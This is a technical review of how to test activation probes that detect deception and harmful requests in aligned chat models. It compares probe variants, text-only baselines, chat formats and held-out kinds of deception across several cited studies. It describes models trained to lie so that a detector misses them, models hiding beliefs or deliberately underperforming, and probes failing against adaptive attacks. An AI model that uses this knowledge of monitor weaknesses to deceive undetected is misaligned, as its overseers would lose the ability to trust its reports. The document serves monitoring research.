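A builder should test a probe on the aligned model itself, using that model's chat format, text the model wrote, and kinds of data that the training set lacked. The builder should then compare the probe's score with the scores of a probe refitted on the aligned model and a classifier that reads only the text. Someone who wants to explain the model's behaviour also has to check that the model uses the information the probe detects.

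Deception probes show why each check is necessary. Unlike a harm probe, which usually classifies a request someone else wrote, a deception probe has to classify the aligned model's own behavior. The deception probes discussed here all come from aligned models and many still fail, so testing is necessary even when the probe comes from the right model.

### The starting point for deception probes

Much of this work builds on a method from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), described in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026). The builder inserts the same simple factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", into a chat model's reply under two system prompts. One prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive one. A logistic regression then learns to predict from the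 activations on the reply which system prompt was used.

The method leaves out the last five tokens of the reply, so the probe's input includes "The blue whale is the" but not how the statement ends. This stops the probe from learning whether the statement is true and is supposed to make it detect the intention to deceive instead. The probe worked well on more realistic deception, with AUCs above 0.96 when a model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on a test.

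Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) replicated the work in *Did you lie?* and found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold. Correcting it reduced detection to 73.2%. Natarajan and colleagues describe later studies in which such probes flagged fiction and harmless role-play as deceptive.

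### Compare the probe with a refitted one

A refitted probe helps locate the cause of a low score. If it does much better than the frozen probe on the same test, the change of model caused the low score. If both do badly, the problem probably lies in the training data or the property itself.

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, made this comparison after preference training that rewarded some lies. They trained a probe on an instruction-tuned model and used it to flag deceptive answers in the preference data. A lie that the probe missed got a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a flagged lie −1. The chance that the training data preferred a lie with reward R to the truth was

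P = eᴿ / (eᴿ + e¹)

This is 73% for a missed lie and 12% for a flagged one, so the model had an incentive to tell lies the probe would miss.

The team measured how often the trained model deceived without detection by running its answers through the original instruct model and applying the original probe to that model's activations. They repeated the measurement with a new probe, trained and tested on the trained model's own activations. The two measurements did not differ meaningfully for Llama-3.1-8B or Llama-3.3-70B.

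The original probe never read the trained model's activations, so the experiment compares two complete detectors rather than testing a frozen probe on a changed model. It suggests that a builder can keep using the old model to read the new model's text, although this requires also running the old model on each answer. Training also kept the model's outputs close to those of a reference version, which may have limited how much its representations changed. The starting model had already been post-trained, so the result provides little evidence about the change from a base model to an aligned one.

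Refitting also won't make a method work if it doesn't suit the lies in question. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, fine-tuned 13 versions of Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender or deliberate underperformance in mathematics. They refitted every detector on each model. The first detector is the Goldowsky-Dill probe. The second, the "did you lie?" probe, reads the activation where the model answers yes or no to that follow-up question. The third uses the model's yes-or-no probabilities on 50 unrelated questions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5.

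| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, fine-tuned liars | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, fine-tuned liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the Goldowsky-Dill probe's failure comes from its threshold, which Cooney and colleagues set to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. If the scores for lies and honest answers were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUC of 0.75 would allow a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold, well above the probe's 0.52. Resetting the threshold could help, but the two sets of scores would still overlap heavily.

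Cooney and colleagues separated the effects of fine-tuning and the behaviour by using a system prompt to make the original models hide the user's gender. The Goldowsky-Dill probe was again near chance in balanced accuracy, so fine-tuning can't be the main cause of its failure there. The "did you lie?" probe reached 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its later decline. A builder can use the same comparison whenever a refitted probe fails.

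### Compare the probe with a classifier that reads only the text

A probe adds little if a program that counts words does equally well. In the earlier comparison by Tsatsos, harm probes had a modest advantage, but *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) shows that a test can easily fail to reveal when a probe has no advantage.

They trained each probe on one dataset of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts, using instruct models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences, was 84% to 100% accurate, and usually more than 95%. The test was therefore easy to pass using word counts alone, though the probes may have used other cues.

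Wang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". A probe for harm should classify the new prompts as harmless. They also had GPT-4o paraphrase the harmless versions to remove the typical phrasing. The table gives accuracy for probes trained on Alpaca's ordinary instructions and the harmful prompts in AdvBench.

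| Instruct model | Original prompts | Harmful content replaced | Replaced and paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The Llama probe still flagged 79% of the prompts after their harmful content was removed, but almost none once the phrasing changed. These probes had mostly learned how AdvBench prompts are worded, which was possible because Alpaca and AdvBench differ in style as well as harmfulness. Other harm probes need not share this fault, since training on harmful and harmless prompts with matching wording leaves less opportunity to learn such a shortcut. But all these probes came from instruct models, so training on the aligned model doesn't prevent the fault.

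Text alone can also reveal many lies. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to detect instructed lies by four chat models. Using only the text of the question and reply, the networks reached an AUC of 0.78 for Mistral 24B and 0.91 for Gemma 27B. Full access to the hidden layers raised both to about 0.99, so the activations added 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma. Across the four models, the layer closest to the output supplied nearly all of the gain, about 0.13 on average.

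An even simpler text rule can match a seemingly good probe. In one part of Liars' Bench, a public collection of lies by chat models, a model falsely denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) found that 125 of the 139 lies by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in this part were denials of knowledge. Checking whether the reply denies knowledge gives an AUC of 0.916 without reading any activations.

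To remove this cue, they kept only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer.", which left 78 lies and 112 honest answers. They also scored these replies with 1,000 random directions to measure what AUC a probe could reach by chance. At the middle layer, directions that contrast deceptive with honest role-play did no better than this random range on Llama. A direction that contrasted answerable with unanswerable questions did better than the random range on two of four models, and narrowly better on a third. The questions still differed between lies and honest answers, so this test controls only for the wording of the reply.

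For models fine-tuned to lie, Al Zami and colleagues added a useful control by giving the same transcript to the model from before fine-tuning. If a probe detects lies equally well in that model, it is relying on the text rather than on anything particular to the fine-tuned model. By this reasoning, Hollinsworth and colleagues' detector didn't need the trained model's internal state, because the original model's internal state on the same transcript was enough to detect the lies.

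### Use the chat template

Even a good truth probe can fail when its training format differs from the deployment format. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) trained two truth probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using the same true and false statements about cities and Spanish words. For the first probe, the model received each statement as raw text, and the probe read the activations at the last token. For the second, a user asked the model to state a fact, the statement followed as the assistant's reply, and the probe read the activations at the token that ends the assistant's turn.

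They tested both probes on the same model's chat answers. The model gave some answers as a normal assistant and others as a character who denies basic facts, such as a flat-earther. The raw-text probe had an AUC of 0.628 and the chat-format probe 0.899. The experiment changed both the token and the template, so this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. The end-of-turn token has the advantage of being the same after every answer, whereas the last word of a statement varies.

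Base-model probes are often trained on raw text, so if one fails in chat, the cause may be the format rather than post-training. The builder can check by fitting two new probes on the aligned model, one on raw text and one in chat format. If the new raw-text probe also fails in chat, the format is enough to explain the failure. The final test should use the full deployed input, including any system prompt, and the same token positions as the live probe.

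### Use text that the model wrote

Text that the model under study did not write can make a deception probe look better than it is. Hollinsworth and colleagues used DolusChat, a dataset in which people or stronger models wrote a truthful and a deceptive answer to each prompt. They also had the Llama models under study write their own pairs, and tried all four combinations of the two sources for detector data and preference-training data.

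The detectors scored highest when trained and tested on DolusChat, probably because its answers are shorter and contain fewer distracting mistakes. When detectors trained on DolusChat were tested on the models' own answers, false alarms rose sharply, a problem that a test on outside text would have missed. On Llama 8B, one of these detectors, set to catch nearly all lies, also flagged more than half of the truthful answers. Training the detector on the model's own answers kept false alarms low on Llama 70B at all but the highest detection rates.

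Even text generated by the aligned model can contain a different kind of deception from the kind the probe is meant to detect. Hollinsworth and colleagues usually obtained deceptive answers by adding an instruction to deceive, but the models sometimes deceived without one. The table gives the chance that the detector scored a deceptive answer above the truthful answer to the same prompt.

| Model | Detector trained on | Unprompted deception |
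|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Model's own answers | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DolusChat answers | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Model's own answers | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | DolusChat answers | 0.53 |

The figure for prompted deception was between 0.90 and 1.00. At the threshold used, the detector flagged only 9% of the unprompted lies on the 8B model and 2% on the 70B model.

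This did not show in the 70B model's overall AUC of 0.98 because only 122 of its 2,928 deceptive test answers were unprompted. The overall AUC is the average of the AUCs for the two kinds of lie, weighted by their shares. A detector that ranked every prompted lie correctly and every unprompted one at random would score 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.98. Builders should therefore report results for each kind of deception separately.

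Hollinsworth and colleagues don't take the result as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the unprompted lies it missed were subtle. In one case, an AI had to report that explosives had passed through its checkpoint. Both the "truthful" and the "deceptive" answer disclosed this in nearly the same words, and their scores differed by less than 0.01. Some of the labels are therefore debatable. Still, success on instructed lies doesn't predict success on unprompted ones, which are closer to what a monitor would have to catch.

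The labels also require evidence of what the model believes. For prompted lies, Cooney and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Lies are harder to verify in models fine-tuned to lie, because a model trained to deny something may have learned to produce the denial automatically or come to believe it.

Cooney and colleagues therefore looked for the hidden belief in the model's written reasoning and tested whether it affected other tasks. For example, they asked for a French translation whose grammar depends on the user's gender. Their models acted on the trained belief about gender in 60% of such tests for Qwen 3.5 and 78% for Qwen 3.6. An older model from another team, trained to believe that the user is female, still assumed a male user 23% of the time. If a probe finds no lie in a model like that, the error may be in the label rather than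 the probe.

This form of verification introduces a selection bias. A language model that judged the written reasoning outperformed every probe on the fine-tuned liars, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the team had selected examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

### Test on kinds of data that were missing from training

Testing a probe on random held-out examples isn't enough, because they contain the same shortcuts as the training data. In Goyal and colleagues' study, the detectors had an average AUC of 0.99 on new examples of instructed lying but only 0.67 on other types of lie. When a model chose a wrong answer because the user had stated a harmful purpose, the detectors for Llama and Mistral performed close to chance. Training on more than about 560 transcripts improved results on the original type of lie but usually made results on other types slightly worse.

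Harm probes show a similar drop. Wang and colleagues trained one on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using Alpaca and a harmful dataset called BeaverTails. It was 99.5% accurate on held-out prompts from these sources but caught only 29.0% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 41.7% of those in AdvBench. These figures depend on a fixed threshold, so a builder should also report AUC.

Natarajan and colleagues asked whether one deception probe could detect many kinds of deception. They trained probes on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B with 57 pairs of honest and dishonest system prompts. Some pairs described specific behaviours, such as concealment or lying under pressure. They tested the probes on ten datasets.

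| Choice of probe | Mean AUC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Standard Goldowsky-Dill prompts | 0.689 |
| Single probe with the best average on validation data | 0.721 |
| Best specialised probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

The last figure is optimistic because the team chose each specialised probe after seeing its test results. But the largest gain, from 0.374 to 0.697, came on a dataset where models lie under pressure, and the winning prompts described that situation. Natarajan and colleagues recommend choosing a probe for a particular threat instead of looking for a universal one.

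Training one probe on every kind of lie may be another solution, since Ying and colleagues found earlier that such a probe did about as well as specialized probes. This is compatible with Natarajan and colleagues' finding, because each of their probes learned from a single pair of prompts. Pooling works when the builder has examples of every kind of lie that matters. That is hard to guarantee, so the test should hold whole kinds of deception out of training, even for a pooled probe.

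Another test is to reverse a cue that usually accompanies the truth. Von Klinski and colleagues noticed that the label in their first test could be inferred from the system prompt alone, because every false answer came from a character and every true one from the normal assistant. They then placed both answers after the same character prompt. In a separate test, they made the correct answer break a formatting instruction and the wrong answer follow it. The table gives AUCs for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. An AUC below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank false answers as more truthful.

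| Probe | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, raw text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Truth, chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, honesty instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| von Klinski and colleagues' own | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

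Several probes with similar results in the first column had very different results in the second. Some of these failures depend on how a lie is defined. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the normal assistant would say, so a probe that tracks the character's beliefs fails their test. Such a probe might still suit someone who wants to know whether the character is being sincere.

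### Why the data can matter more than the model

A probe can learn any feature that separates its training examples. If true answers in the training data always follow instructions and false ones always break them, the builder can't tell from the training score which difference the probe has learned.

For example, suppose activations have two entries. The first is 1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, and the second is 2 if the answer follows instructions and −2 if it doesn't. In the training data, every true answer follows instructions and every false one doesn't, so their activations are (1, 2) and (−1, −2). Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights gives weights proportional to (1, 2), because putting more weight on the larger entry separates the classes equally well with smaller weights overall. With w = (1, 2), the scores are 5 and −5, so the probe classifies every training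 example correctly.

In the test, a true answer that breaks an instruction has the activation (1, −2) and scores −3, while a false answer that follows the instruction has the activation (−1, 2) and scores 3. The AUC falls from 1 to 0 even though the model still represents truth clearly. Refitting the probe on another model with the same data would probably repeat the error if that model also represents instruction-following strongly. Adding training examples in which truth and instruction-following disagree removes the problem, because the probe then has to rely on the first entry, which represents truth.

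Von Klinski and colleagues built their own probe this way. Some of its training questions came with an instruction to always give the wrong answer, so the truthful reply broke the instruction. Its perfect score on the instruction test is unsurprising, because the training data covered that confusion, but it also did best with the character prompts, which were not in its training data. Other confusions probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three of the team's tests for specific confusions but had an AUC of only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

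Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the system prompts, factual statements, layer and tokens to measure how much each choice matters. The choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in AUC, while the layer explained 2.7%, the statements 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%. On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the prompts explained 71.0%. They didn't compare base with aligned models, so their results can't be used to rank that choice against the others.

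Moving Tsatsos's harm probes from base to aligned models changed their AUC by about 0.05 at most. Within a single aligned model, changing a truth probe's format and token made a difference of 0.27, and moving to new types of lie lowered the performance of Goyal and colleagues' detectors by 0.32. The comparison is rough because these figures come from separate studies of different properties, and some base-model probes transfer much worse than Tsatsos's. But the results suggest that a builder with good base-model data and poor aligned-model data should improve the aligned-model data before assuming that a refitted probe will do better.

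### Check whether the model uses the direction

A builder who wants to explain deception also needs to steer the model along the probe's direction and see whether its honesty changes. Random directions of the same length should have less effect, and the model's general ability should remain intact, because steering that damages the model can also change its answers. The earlier steering experiments on truth and refusal show that a base-model direction can pass this test for one property and largely fail it for another.

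Al Zami and colleagues ran a small steering test on a direction that contrasts deceptive with honest role-play. Steering along it made the model disclose a hidden fact less often. But at the middle layer of Llama, the same direction could not separate false from honest denials when the wording was identical. A direction can therefore influence deception without reliably detecting it, so a probe that passes the steering test still needs the other tests.

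A filter, which is judged only by its errors, can do without this test.

### What developers report doing

The accounts from Google DeepMind and Anthropic concern harmful requests rather than deception. In both, the developers trained probes on the model they wanted to protect.

At Google DeepMind, Kramár and colleagues tested their Gemini 2.5 Flash probes only on data that differed from the training and validation sets. The test data included long inputs, multi-turn conversations, known jailbreaks and automatically generated attacks. The harmless examples included legitimate security requests that closely resemble cyberattacks. The team also compared the probes with prompted Gemini models that read the text, and the best probes did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro at a small fraction of the cost. Google drew on these findings for the probes it now uses in public versions of Gemini.

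*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025) describes probes on the largest model of the Claude 3 Sonnet family. The classifiers labeled "Base" in its charts are separate pre-trained models fine-tuned to classify text, not probes trained on a base model.

The team trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which were requests for help with biological weapons. The harmful test prompts included disguises that were not in the training data and about 2,500 successful attacks by human testers. Some of the harmless test prompts came from OR-Bench. The team measured detection at false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, the range that matters for a working filter, instead of ordinary AUC.

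One probe averaged the activations over the whole prompt and did worse than even the smallest stand-alone classifier, because a little dangerous text gets lost in a long input. A better version scored each token separately and kept a running average,

EMAₜ = 0.5·sₜ + 0.5·EMAₜ₋₁

where sₜ is the score of token t. Its final score is the highest value that the average reaches. If 10 consecutive tokens in a prompt of 1,000 score 1 and the rest score 0, the ordinary average is only 0.01, but the running average rises to 0.999. This probe performed between stand-alone classifiers that need about 2% and 9% of the main model's computation, while adding almost none itself.

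The human testers had attacked other classifiers without knowing about these probes, so the results don't show how well the probes resist someone who targets them directly. Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. A builder who expects deliberate misuse therefore needs to have testers attack the finished probe on the deployed model.
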